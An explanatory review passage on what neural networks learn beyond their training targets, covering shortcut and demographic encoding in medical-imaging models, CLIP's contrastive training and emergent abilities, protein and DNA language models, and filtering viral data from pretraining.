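| Test | How to read the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use images from one machine and one site | A fall in accuracy suggests a recording artefact | Lee and colleagues used one scanner model at one site, and accuracy was still 96% |
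| Blur or crop out part of the anatomy | A fall shows that the removed part mattered | Cropping to the heart reduced accuracy to 55% |
| Compare people who are alike in age, weight or illness | A fall suggests that the network was recognising that factor | Gichoya and colleagues still found an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 within BMI groups |
| Test at other hospitals | A fall suggests a local artefact or custom | The AUC for race was still 0.91 or more, but only within the US |
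| Predict something implausible from the same images | Success shows that the images contain usable shortcuts | Networks predicted the avoidance of beer from knee X-rays |

Na and Ahn (2026), in *Deep Learning for Schatzker Classification on Anteroposterior Radiographs*, show that such checks can need few resources. They applied four controls to a network that grades knee fractures, to separate how the fracture, the surrounding anatomy, annotations on the image and the way the archive was assembled each contributed to its performance.

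However, comparing similar people can hide real effects. If low income affects the chest through poor nutrition, matching patients by weight removes part of that effect along with the confounding. A network that fails on matched patients may still have detected a real physical difference among unmatched ones. The most direct test would be to X-ray the same people again on a different machine, which would change the recording but not their bodies.

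### Whether disease detectors use what they encode

All the networks that recognised race, insurance or diet were trained to do so. A hospital would more often use a network trained to detect disease, and the concern is that such a network might also recognise race, and that this might affect its diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that AI models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". They did not measure such differences themselves, but relied on earlier work such as *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), which found that networks were more likely to label ill patients as healthy if they were Black or female.

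Their own evidence was a probe that could recognise race from the internal numbers of a disease detector. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why this doesn't show that the detector uses race. The probe learns its own weights for the numbers that feed the detector's last layer, so it can use information that the last layer ignores.

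A network must encode a patient's group to use it in predicting disease, but it can encode the group without using it. Suppose that a network reduces each X-ray to two independent numbers, *a* and *b*, which follow the same bell curve. The disease score is *a* + *b*, and the patient's group depends on whether *a* − *b* is positive. A probe could identify the group perfectly from *a* and *b*, but the disease score would be unrelated to the group. The heart scans provide a real example. Lee and colleagues trained networks to outline the heart, including some trained only on White volunteers, which had no differences between groups to exploit. A simple classifier could still read race from these networks with 95% accuracy, the same as from networks trained on both groups.

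Glocker and colleagues also re-examined the gaps in diagnosis. They set a detector's threshold so that it wrongly labelled 20% of all patients with an abnormality "no finding". Among Black patients, the rate was 23% in CheXpert and 25% in MIMIC-CXR. When the team resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, these rates fell to 20% and 21%. Most of this gap thus came from differences between the patient groups, though smaller gaps in the detection of fluid around the lungs remained. The original gap would still affect a hospital whose patients have the original mix.

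Other evidence suggests that detectors do use demographic information. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes a study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which the detectors that best predicted race, sex and age also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. Retraining reduced the gaps, but large gaps reappeared in some models when the team tested them on data from other hospitals. The correlation doesn't establish that the ability to predict demographics causes the gaps, since some feature of the training could increase both.

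To measure use more directly, researchers can remove an attribute from a network's internal numbers and see how much worse the diagnosis becomes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, did this for 24 attributes and ten findings in MIMIC-CXR, with six general-purpose networks:

| Attribute | AUC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
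|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex and race more strongly than heart failure, but diagnosis depended much less on sex and race. Removing race information barely changed the gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. However, the method removed only information that a linear classifier can use, and a more flexible probe could still recognise race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim's team kept the networks frozen, while Yang's trained theirs to diagnose disease, which may partly explain why the two studies suggest different conclusions.

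How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in how much diagnosis depended on the attribute. How strongly the networks encoded the attribute explained less than one additional percentage point. Before training a detector, a hospital could therefore use its records to get a rough idea of which attributes the detector is likely to depend on. The forecast ranks attributes better than it estimates the size of the effect, which it predicted badly for four of the ten findings. No one has tested it at a second hospital.

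A network may not have used a shortcut even if removing information about an attribute makes its diagnoses worse. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, so removing information about age may also remove signs of glaucoma. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (Sharma, November 2026) proposed a test to distinguish these cases. It pairs each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, so that neither attribute predicts the illness, and then repeats the removal. This should still reduce accuracy if the disease and ageing change the image in the same way, but not if the network used age as a shortcut.

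Sharma applied this test to six networks for retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Before patients were matched, removing age and sex reduced accuracy in all 12 combinations of network and disease, by up to 0.09 in AUC. After matching, no loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect. For an enlarged heart, a small loss remained when Sharma matched patients on age alone, but it disappeared when he matched them on sex as well. The networks had therefore used age and sex mainly as shortcuts. The test could miss a small biological overlap, and Sharma didn't apply it to race or match patients by the machine used.

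The networks that encoded age most strongly weren't always those that lost the most accuracy when Sharma removed age and sex. Further training can also strengthen a shortcut without changing the AUC. Sharma fine-tuned one network on a small glaucoma dataset whose healthy volunteers were younger than its patients. The AUC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, so the network had become more likely to give older people with healthy eyes a high score.

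## Image recognition learned from web captions

Researchers needed thousands of labelled images to train a network to recognise race or insurance type from X-rays. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, can instead take any list of descriptions a user types and pick the one that best fits a picture. Its developers trained it only to match web images with their captions, but during development they noticed that it was learning to read text in images and to recognise places.

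### Matching images with captions

CLIP is a simplified version of ConVIRT, which *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (2020) introduced to learn from medical images and the text that medical experts routinely write about them. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP from random starting values on 400 million pairs of images and captions, while ConVIRT and similar projects had used one or two hundred thousand images. To collect the pairs, the team searched for captions containing any of 500,000 terms, mainly words and names from Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term.

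The team first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly because people describe the same picture in many ways. Predicting the words without their order was three times as efficient, and predicting only which caption belonged to which image was four times as efficient as that.

This last approach is called contrastive training. One network turns each image into an embedding, and another does the same for each caption. The program then computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption in the batch. Here is an invented batch of three pairs:

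| | "our dog on the beach" | "a bowl of noodles" | "the Eiffel Tower at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Photo of the noodles | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Photo of the tower | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. The program multiplies the similarities by a scale factor, say 10, and applies softmax to each row. The first row becomes 3, 1 and 2, so the dog's own caption gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e¹ + e²), or 0.665. The loss for that row is −ln 0.665, or 0.41. The program does the same for each column, which amounts to choosing the right image for each caption, and averages the six losses. The result is 0.33, compared with 1.10 for guessing. For N pairs, where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and caption j and t is the scale factor, the formula is

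loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( e^(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t·sᵢⱼ) ) + log( e^(t·sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(t·sⱼᵢ) ) ]

As in word2vec, training raises the similarity of real pairs and lowers that of random ones. CLIP's batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions. If an image shows a dog, dozens of the wrong captions might also mention one. Recognizing any detail that captions tend to mention, such as the breed, the city or the words on a sign, helps the model match the image to the right caption and so lowers the loss.

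### Class names as captions

ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million labelled training images. To use CLIP on it, Radford and colleagues wrote a caption for every category, such as "A photo of a goldfish." CLIP assigns each image to the category whose caption is most similar to it. It classified 76.2% of images correctly without any training on ImageNet's labelled images, matching the original ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on all 1.28 million. An earlier attempt to learn from web text had reached 11.5%, and the best specialised system at the time reached 88.4%.

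Accuracy depends on how the captions are worded. Writing a full sentence instead of only the category's name added 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 different wordings added another 3.5. A name alone can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for cranes that are birds and cranes that are construction machines.

The team did use labelled images during development, when it repeatedly checked CLIP's scores on them. It also checked whether the training data contained test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

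CLIP was also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of picture. A system that scored 88.3% on ImageNet recognised 47.6% of sketches of the same categories, while CLIP recognised 60.2%. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's embeddings using ImageNet's labels raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but lowered it to 57.4% on the sketches. Part of what the classifier learned from the labels was therefore specific to ImageNet's photographs.

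Results on other datasets varied enormously. These scores come from a version of CLIP that scored 75.3% on ImageNet:

| Task | Number of choices | CLIP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 10 | 99.3% | 10% |
| Breeds of cat and dog | 37 | 93.5% | 2.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 87.2% | 10% |
| Land types in satellite images | 10 | 59.9% | 10% |
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue | 2 | 58.8% | 50% |
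| German traffic signs | 43 | 50.3% | 2.3% |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 36.1% | 1% |
| Number of objects in a scene | 8 | 24.3% | 12.5% |
| Distance to the nearest car | 4 | 23.1% | 25% |

Five people asked to name cat and dog breeds without seeing examples averaged 54%, but most people would easily beat CLIP at counting objects. CLIP's failure on handwritten digits is even odder. Its best version read 88% of them correctly, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods, reached 92.5%. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost no images that looked like these digits.

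CLIP's embeddings contain more information than these scores suggest. A simple classifier trained on them with labelled examples identified 99.2% of the digits and counted correctly 57.8% of the time. CLIP may therefore fail with captions only because training did not connect the information with the right words.

The average error of CLIP models fell smoothly as the models got larger, over a 44-fold range of computing power. Results on individual tasks varied much less regularly with size. Counting accuracy, for example, was 28% in one model and 17% in a larger one.

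### Reading, famous faces and concept neurons

Radford and colleagues report that CLIP began to show a primitive ability to read early in its development, and that this ability improved during the project. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues credit Alec Radford with observing it first. The developers had hoped for a broad range of abilities, so CLIP's general success was no surprise, but their account suggests that they found this ability by looking at the model rather than by planning for it.

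CLIP recognised 90% of single words cropped from photographs but only 51% of street numbers. A harder test used sentences from film reviews, turned into images. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings of these images correctly identified 80.5% of them as praise or criticism, about the same as a classifier given the words themselves as word vectors. None of the 56 other image models tested exceeded 59%.

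The training captions explain much of this ability. Digitally produced text is common in web images, and captions often repeat it, so matching the words in the two is an easy way to pair an image with its caption. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) attributes the ability to such captions.

CLIP had also learned to connect faces with names. It chose the right name for 59.2% of photographs when given 100 celebrities' names, and for 43.3% when given 1,000. It needed only the typed list of names, with no training on a labelled set of faces. Systems built for this task did better.

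Goh's team studied the model's individual neurons, which are single numbers in its layers that rise or fall with the input. They collected the images that raised each neuron most, and adjusted artificial images to raise it further. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Contrastive training plausibly explains this, since all three tend to appear with similar captions.

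Such neurons also make CLIP easy to fool. One responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers used it to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Even handwritten text in a photograph often changed the classification. These experiments show that the neurons affect how CLIP classifies images, which a probe alone could not establish.

### Why a fixed list of tests is not enough

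A conventional image classifier has a fixed set of classes, so its developers can test all of them. CLIP's users choose the classes, and each set they choose makes a different classifier. Users could choose ten classes from a list of 1,000 words in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, so CLIP's developers can't test every classifier.

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's audit of the model, showed how much the choice of labels affects CLIP's classifications. The researchers gave CLIP 10,000 photographs of faces and a list of labels for race and gender, plus words for criminals and animals. It put 4.9% of all the faces in an animal category, but about 14% of the Black faces. People under 20 were also especially likely to receive a criminal or animal label. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, 32.3% of them did, and this fell to 8.7% when the researchers added the word "child" to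 the list without changing the model.

Radford's team found a similar effect with surveillance camera images. CLIP chose the right description of the scene from at least six options 91.8% of the time. When the team added a close alternative, such as "parking lot with red car" for a parking lot with a white car, accuracy dropped to 51.1%.

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that many abilities of a model like CLIP are discovered only when someone tests for them. They recommended studying a model in the setting where someone plans to use it. Such a study would catch a missing "child" label in the planned use, but it would miss an ability that nobody has thought to look for, which is also a problem with language models.

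### Working out where a photograph was taken

The developers also noticed that CLIP recognised many places, so they built a test from photographs taken in 211 countries and territories. The version in the table above named the right country or territory 32.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. About a fifth of the test images were also in the training data, but this raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The captions of those copies often didn't mention the location, so CLIP had not simply memorised the answers.

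Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with systems built to work out where a photograph was taken. They used CLIP to find the most similar image to each test photograph in a collection of one million, and took that image's coordinates as the estimate. This placed 32.9% of photographs within 25 km of the correct location and 43.0% within 200 km. PlaNet, a 2016 network built for the task, had placed 24.5% and 37.6% within those distances, while the best system in the comparison placed 43.0% and 51.9%.

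General-purpose models that accept images and text have since become far more accurate. The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity* reports that in one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right city for 79.0% of images and GPT-5 for 67.1%. GeoVista, a small open model made for geolocation, placed 52.8% of its predictions within 3 km of the true location, compared with 64.5% for Gemini.

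*Not Where You Think* (2026) tested two smaller commercial models on another set of photographs. The median error was 9.2 km for Gemini-3-Flash and 28.9 km for GPT-5-mini, but the mean errors were 521 km and 1,321 km because a few guesses were very far off. CLIP's median error in the earlier comparison was between 200 and 750 km. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the photographs differ, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

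Newer models aren't always better. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, describes a trial of 24 models in which Google AI Mode did best and GPT-5 was a considerable step down. *Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models with web search and found that accuracy also depends on the region, with scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. Searching the web and reasoning at length did not reliably help when an image contained few clues.

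Some of the measured skill may come from shortcuts. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that information about the photographer can leak into geolocation tests and change which system ranks highest. A model that recognises a photographer's style or camera could guess the place from where that person usually works.

How the models locate photographs is still largely unexplained. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, in their own photographs, but they couldn't find a neuron for the city. Today's models can describe their reasoning in words, but *GeoRC* (2026) found that Gemini and GPT-5, which rivalled human experts at locating photographs, were worse than the experts at giving reasons that someone could check. The open models Llama and Qwen gave explanations only slightly better than those a language model invented when given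 the location but not the photograph.

### How often a concept appears in the training data

The main explanation that makes CLIP's success less impressive is that its training data already contained most of the concepts in the tests. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, ranging from species of fish to actions such as brushing teeth. They counted how often each concept occurred in five public training datasets of between 3 million and 400 million image-caption pairs. A pair counted only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture.

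They compared these counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. In the CLIP models, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples thus adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Suppose CLIP recognises concepts with 100 examples 30% of the time and those with 1,000 examples 40% of the time. It should then reach 50% at 10,000 examples, but would need a million to reach 70%. Banko and Brill had found the same pattern in experiments on confusable words. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

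Udandarao and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises with a concept's frequency only because common concepts have more training images that closely resemble the test images. They removed the 50 million most similar images from a dataset of 200 million and trained a model on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relation with frequency remained. It also held for models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

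The team then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points, though the gap was narrower for the most capable models. The test may exaggerate the effect of rarity, because many rare concepts are also hard to tell apart from similar ones, such as a wormsnake from other snakes.

Udandarao and colleagues concluded that such results should not be called "zero-shot". The dispute is partly about terminology, because Radford's team had explicitly used the term for datasets the model had not trained on, rather than for categories absent from its training data. CLIP did learn from people's descriptions of images, but people wrote them for their own purposes, not as labels for a test.

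The evidence from frequency is mostly correlational, and common things may also be easier to recognise. An experiment by Radford and colleagues comes closer to showing a cause. They trained the same network on two datasets of equal size, one from the photo-sharing site Flickr and the other from CLIP's broader web collection. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 29.6% for the Flickr model and 30.0% for the other. But the Flickr model scored 19.9% on bird species and 48.6% on flowers, compared with 4.5% and 21.7% for the other model, which was better at cars. The team suspected the Flickr model did better on birds and flowers because Flickr has so many photographs of them.

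Developers could therefore predict much of what a model like CLIP will recognise by counting concepts in the training data before they train it. They may not need the final dataset, because concept frequencies in the four datasets used for CLIP models were correlated at 0.63 to 0.97. However, the published curves average many concepts at each frequency, so a forecast for a single concept would be less reliable. This method also covers only the concepts that someone thinks to count, and it is a poor guide to skills. For example, CLIP is bad at counting objects even though number words are common in captions.

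### Combinations missing from the data

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on real images containing objects that had each appeared in the training data but never together. How often the objects had appeared separately predicted how well CLIP did on the combination, across models of different designs and sizes. The models could therefore apply what they had learned about each object to new combinations. Radford's team had seen something similar with videos of unusual actions such as "hammering a phone", on which CLIP beat the previous best system by 10 points.

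But rare combinations of concepts remain harder to recognize. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) generated artificial images of many pairs of concepts and compared CLIP's accuracy with the pairs' pointwise mutual information, the measure of co-occurrence that explains word2vec. The correlation was 0.99, and accuracy was 18 points higher for pairs that often occur together than for pairs that rarely do. Larger models narrowed this gap only a little. Balancing the training data across pairs would be impractical, because Udandarao's 4,029 concepts alone form about 8 million pairs.

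## Protein structure and function learned from sequences alone

Protein language models learn from sequences that evolution produced, whereas the word vectors, Delphi-2M and CLIP learned from records made by people. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually hundreds of them, of 20 common kinds. It folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what it does. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, trained transformers to fill in missing amino acids and found information about the folded shape in the networks' internal numbers, although the training data contained only sequences. The researchers had hoped to find something like this. Scientists still dispute how the models do it. Larger models predict shapes better but often predict the effects of mutations worse.

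### From words to amino acids

Rives, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning*, used the same masked-token training as BERT, with amino acids in place of words. Their largest dataset had 250 million sequences and 86 billion amino acids from all kinds of organisms. They were unsure whether methods built for language would work on proteins, which arise in a very different way.

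Researchers had reason to expect some success. Mutations occur at random, but an organism with a broken protein tends to leave fewer descendants, so the sequences that survive show which changes a protein can tolerate. Two positions that touch in the folded protein often change together, because a change at one can require a matching change at the other.

Suppose a protein has 1,000 known relatives. At position 12, half of them have a positively charged amino acid and half have a negatively charged one, and the same is true at position 80. If the positions were independent, about 250 relatives would have a positive charge at 12 and a negative one at 80. If 480 do, the two positions probably attract each other in the folded protein, even though 67 others lie between them in the chain. A model that ignores position 12 can give the right charge at position 80 a probability of only 0.5, for a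 loss of 0.69, while one that uses position 12 can give it 0.96, for a loss of 0.04. Masked-token training therefore rewards a network for learning which positions touch, without giving it any information about shapes.

Biologists had used such patterns for decades. The standard method collects a protein's relatives, lines up their matching positions and fits a separate statistical model to each family. Rives and colleagues instead trained one network on all families, and gave it one sequence at a time with no relatives alongside. They then tested for structure with simple linear classifiers, a kind of probe, on proteins whose overall fold did not occur among the probe's training examples:

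| Information used | Local structure, accuracy | Long-range contacts, precision |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 41.3% | 8.4% |
| Statistics from aligned relatives | 48.0% | 32.6% |
| ESM-1b, the best trained transformer | 70.6% | 42.8% |

Local structure is the shape of each stretch of the chain, such as a helix or a strand, sorted into eight classes. A long-range contact is a pair of amino acids that touch despite being at least 24 positions apart in the chain. For a protein of length L, the contact score is based on how many of the L pairs ranked highest by the probe really touch. The untrained network's low scores show that the information came from training and not from the probe.

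The table slightly overstates the transformer's advantage, because linear probes make poor use of the older statistics. With deep networks instead, ESM-1b's features were about level with the older ones on local structure (71.6% against 71.2%) and behind a leading system's features on contacts (56.9% against 59.4%). Combining that system's features with those of an earlier transformer raised contact precision to 63.3%, so the transformer's features contained information that the older method missed.

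Variety in the training data mattered more than one might expect. A transformer with 670 million parameters reached a perplexity of 8.5 on new protein families when trained on a diverse collection of sequences, 10.3 when trained on a collection dominated by close relatives, and 15.0 when trained on 1% of the diverse collection. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, or roughly the number of amino acids that remain plausible at each position, so lower is better.

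### Contact maps from attention

A contact map is a grid that marks which pairs of amino acids in a protein touch. Attention produces a grid with the same layout, containing a weight for every pair of positions in the sequence. ESM-1b has 660 attention heads, the parallel attention operations in its layers, and each produces its own grid of weights. Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) tested whether any of these grids match real contacts in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*.

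Researchers left ESM-1b unchanged and fitted a logistic regression that combined its 660 grids into one prediction. The fit used only 20 proteins of known structure, and the test used 14,842 others. The precision for long-range contacts was 41.1%. Gremlin, a leading method that fits a separate model to each protein family, reached 39.3% with carefully assembled sets of related sequences and 31.3% with the sequences used to train ESM-1b.

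Twenty examples are too few to teach a regression what a contact looks like in general, so the contacts must already have been in the attention weights. Further tests support this. With a single labelled protein, precision averaged 35.6%, though it depended heavily on the choice of protein. The best single head, without any weighting, reached 29.3%. A regression trained on Gremlin's predictions for 20 families, instead of known structures, still reached 39.9%.

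ESM-1b's lead over Gremlin was small, and it did better on only 55% of the proteins. Its advantage was clearer for proteins with few known relatives. Gremlin fits a separate model to each protein family, so it has little data for these proteins, whereas ESM-1b is a single network that can apply what it learned from one family to another.

### Scaling up to 15 billion parameters

In *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) trained ESM-2, a series of models with 8 million to 15 billion parameters, on about 65 million different protein sequences. Perplexity fell from 10.45 in the smallest model to 6.37 in the largest.

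To see how much information about a protein's full shape the models contained, the team fitted a network that turns the models' internal numbers into coordinates for every atom. They measured accuracy by TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1, with a score above 0.5 counting as a correct fold. The largest model averaged 0.72 on one set of recently solved structures and 0.55 on CASP14, a set chosen for its difficulty by the organisers of a prediction contest. Across the models, the correlation between perplexity and average TM-score was −0.99 or stronger on both sets. The team could therefore have forecast a new model's average score quite well from its perplexity.

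Predictions for individual proteins improved much less smoothly than the average. For one protein, the typical error in atom positions fell from 7.0 to 3.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) between the models with 35 million and 150 million parameters, but hardly changed among smaller or larger models. Another protein improved only between the models with 3 billion and 15 billion parameters. The average could not be used to predict which protein would improve next.

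The team also built a complete structure predictor, ESMFold, on the 3-billion-parameter model. It averaged 0.83 on the easier set and 0.68 on CASP14, while AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system, scored 0.88 and 0.85. ESMFold is much faster because it doesn't need a set of aligned relatives for each protein, as AlphaFold2 does. The team used it to predict structures for 617 million proteins from microbes in about two weeks, 225 million of them with high confidence.

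ESMFold, however, learned from protein structures as well as sequences. Its developers trained the part that produces the coordinates on about 325,000 experimental structures and 12 million structures predicted by AlphaFold2. The language model still supplied much of the accuracy. Without it, a smaller version's score on another measure of accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.58. ESMFold matched AlphaFold2 on CASP14 proteins where the language model's perplexity was below 7, but did badly where perplexity was high.

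### Folding physics or statistics of motifs

A protein in a cell folds without any information about its relatives, so when ESMFold and similar systems predicted shapes from a single sequence, some researchers wondered whether the models had learned the physics of folding. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) argue in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* that ESM-2 instead stores which short stretches of sequence, or motifs, tend to touch each other, and looks up these pairings when it processes a new protein.

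Their first evidence came from isoforms, variants of a protein that a cell makes by leaving out part of the chain. One isoform of human myoglobin lacks two of the full protein's helices. Without them, the remaining part would have oily patches exposed to water, so it would probably not keep its shape. ESMFold still predicted almost exactly the shape that this part has in the full protein, and the team found the same tendency across 18 isoforms. But nobody has measured the shapes of these isoforms. AlphaFold2 made the same error, so it isn't specific to language models.

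The second experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. The team chose pairs of segments, each 11 amino acids long, that ESM-2 predicted to be in contact. They masked the rest of the protein, which usually made the predicted contact disappear, and then revealed amino acids step by step. For segments close together in the chain, revealing the neighbouring amino acids was about three times as effective at restoring the contact as revealing amino acids scattered along the chain. For distant segments, it was 2.5 times as effective. The two methods should have been about equally effective if the model recognised the whole protein and recalled its fold. For half of the close pairs, about 16 neighbours on each side were enough to restore the contact. In a starch-binding protein, a contact between two helices was absent with 13 neighbours on each side and fully present with 14.

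Storage space also favours motifs. There are about 20,000 known protein families. If an average protein has 256 positions, a complete table of how every pair of positions varies together would need

20,000 × (256 × 255 / 2) × 20² ≈ 261 billion numbers

which is far more than ESM-2 has. If each position has only about four contacts that matter, the total drops to about 4 billion, close to the size at which ESM-2 models stop improving much. Motifs that many families share would reduce it further.

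The masking experiment is good evidence that ESM-2 can predict a contact without the whole protein. It is weaker evidence that the model never uses whole folds, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a long enough stretch of neighbours could also identify the family. They also argue that a model of physics, unlike ESM-2, would not depend on how many relatives a protein has in the training data. That argument is less convincing, since a network could learn some physics from well-covered families and apply it poorly elsewhere. Still, none of these results requires physics to explain it, and a motif table with shared entries would explain both the success on unfamiliar families and the failure on isoforms.

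*Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* accepts that the models capture which amino acids are likely in a given context, but argues that this is different from working out how a set of sequences descended from one another. The paper warns against assuming that the distance between two embeddings measures their evolutionary relationship, as researchers often do.

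### Mutation effects and model size

A protein language model can also estimate whether a mutation is harmful, although nobody trains it on examples of harmful mutations. The program masks the position and compares the probabilities of the new and the original amino acid:

score = log( p(new) / p(original) )

If the model gives the original leucine a probability of 0.60 and the mutant proline 0.03, the score is ln(0.03/0.60), or −3.0, which suggests that the mutation damages the protein. A score near zero suggests a harmless change. Researchers check these scores against experiments in which they measure how well thousands of mutants of one protein work. ProteinGym, the usual benchmark, collects 217 of these experiments and reports the rank correlation between the scores and the measurements.

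Larger models do not always predict protein fitness better, even though perplexity and structure prediction both improve with size. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters beat those with 3 billion and 15 billion on 154 of the ProteinGym experiments. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* reports that performance peaked at the same size for 94 human proteins.

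Hou and colleagues traced the decline to overconfidence. The training objective rewards a high probability for the amino acid actually present. In PTEN, a protein that helps to prevent tumours, the largest model gave the original amino acid a probability close to 1 at nearly every position. It therefore gave almost every mutation a very bad score, although only about 20% were harmful in experiments. The smallest model instead scored almost every mutation near zero. Both models' scores had correlations below 0.3 with the experimental results, while those of the model with 150 million parameters reached 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability.

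Across proteins, performance was best when the model gave the original amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. Near that value, ESM-2 models of every size did about equally well. Users can calculate this probability without experiments and use it as a rough sign of when to distrust a model. Models trained on a single protein family showed no such peak.

The results also depend partly on chance. Hou's team compared five models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting point of training. For about 10% of proteins, the average loss on the original sequence differed by more than 0.5 between models. In the most extreme case, the loss was 1.1 in one model and 2.3 in another, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.33 and 0.10.

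Two other papers suggest that the problem extends beyond the number of parameters. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on the sequences available in different years from 2011 to 2024 and found no clear pattern of mutation scores improving with more data. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) took predictions from each layer of ESM-2 and found that models with 650 million parameters or more reached most of their accuracy by the middle layers. The later layers still serve the training objective but add little to the prediction of mutation effects.

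### From proteins to genomes

Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in 2025, applies next-token training to DNA. Its training data contain about nine trillion of DNA's four letters, taken from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life. The largest version has 40 billion parameters, and its architecture combines convolutions with attention so that it can process very long stretches of DNA.

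The DNA model scores genetic variants zero-shot, much as ESM models score mutations. It computes the probability of a stretch of DNA with and without the variant, and a much lower probability with the variant suggests harm. Because the input is DNA, this also works for variants outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, which a protein model can't score. But the score reflects what evolution has tolerated rather than what makes people ill. The model could easily miss a variant that causes disease only in old age, because such a variant may have had little effect on how many children its carriers had.

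Models of this kind can also generate DNA. In 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models, which had been trained only to predict the next letter of DNA, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked in the laboratory, though this success also depended on the researchers' judgement in choosing which ones to test.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

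As a precaution against misuse, Evo 2's training data excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Nobody could predict what a model trained on those genomes would be able to do, and testing after training could only find a dangerous ability that already existed. Leaving them out required only a judgment about which data a dangerous ability would probably depend on. CLIP's results give this approach some support, since its accuracy on a concept depended heavily on how often the concept appeared in training.

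Testing whether omitting training data has the intended effect requires two models that differ only in the omitted data, and Evo 2 has no otherwise identical counterpart trained on unfiltered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for protein models. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with the ESM-2 architecture at five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

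Leaving viral data out of training hardly changed performance on other proteins. On viral proteins, the correlation with mutation experiments fell by 0.068 in the model with 650 million parameters and by 0.124 in the one with 3 billion. Smaller models showed no significant fall, so a trial on a small model would have missed the effect. The gap grew with model size because the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 between the smallest and largest unfiltered models, compared with 0.071 for the filtered ones.

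That smaller rise also shows a limit of the method. The filtered models got better at viral proteins without training on any, presumably because viral proteins have much in common with other proteins. A single family of viruses also accounted for most of the loss.

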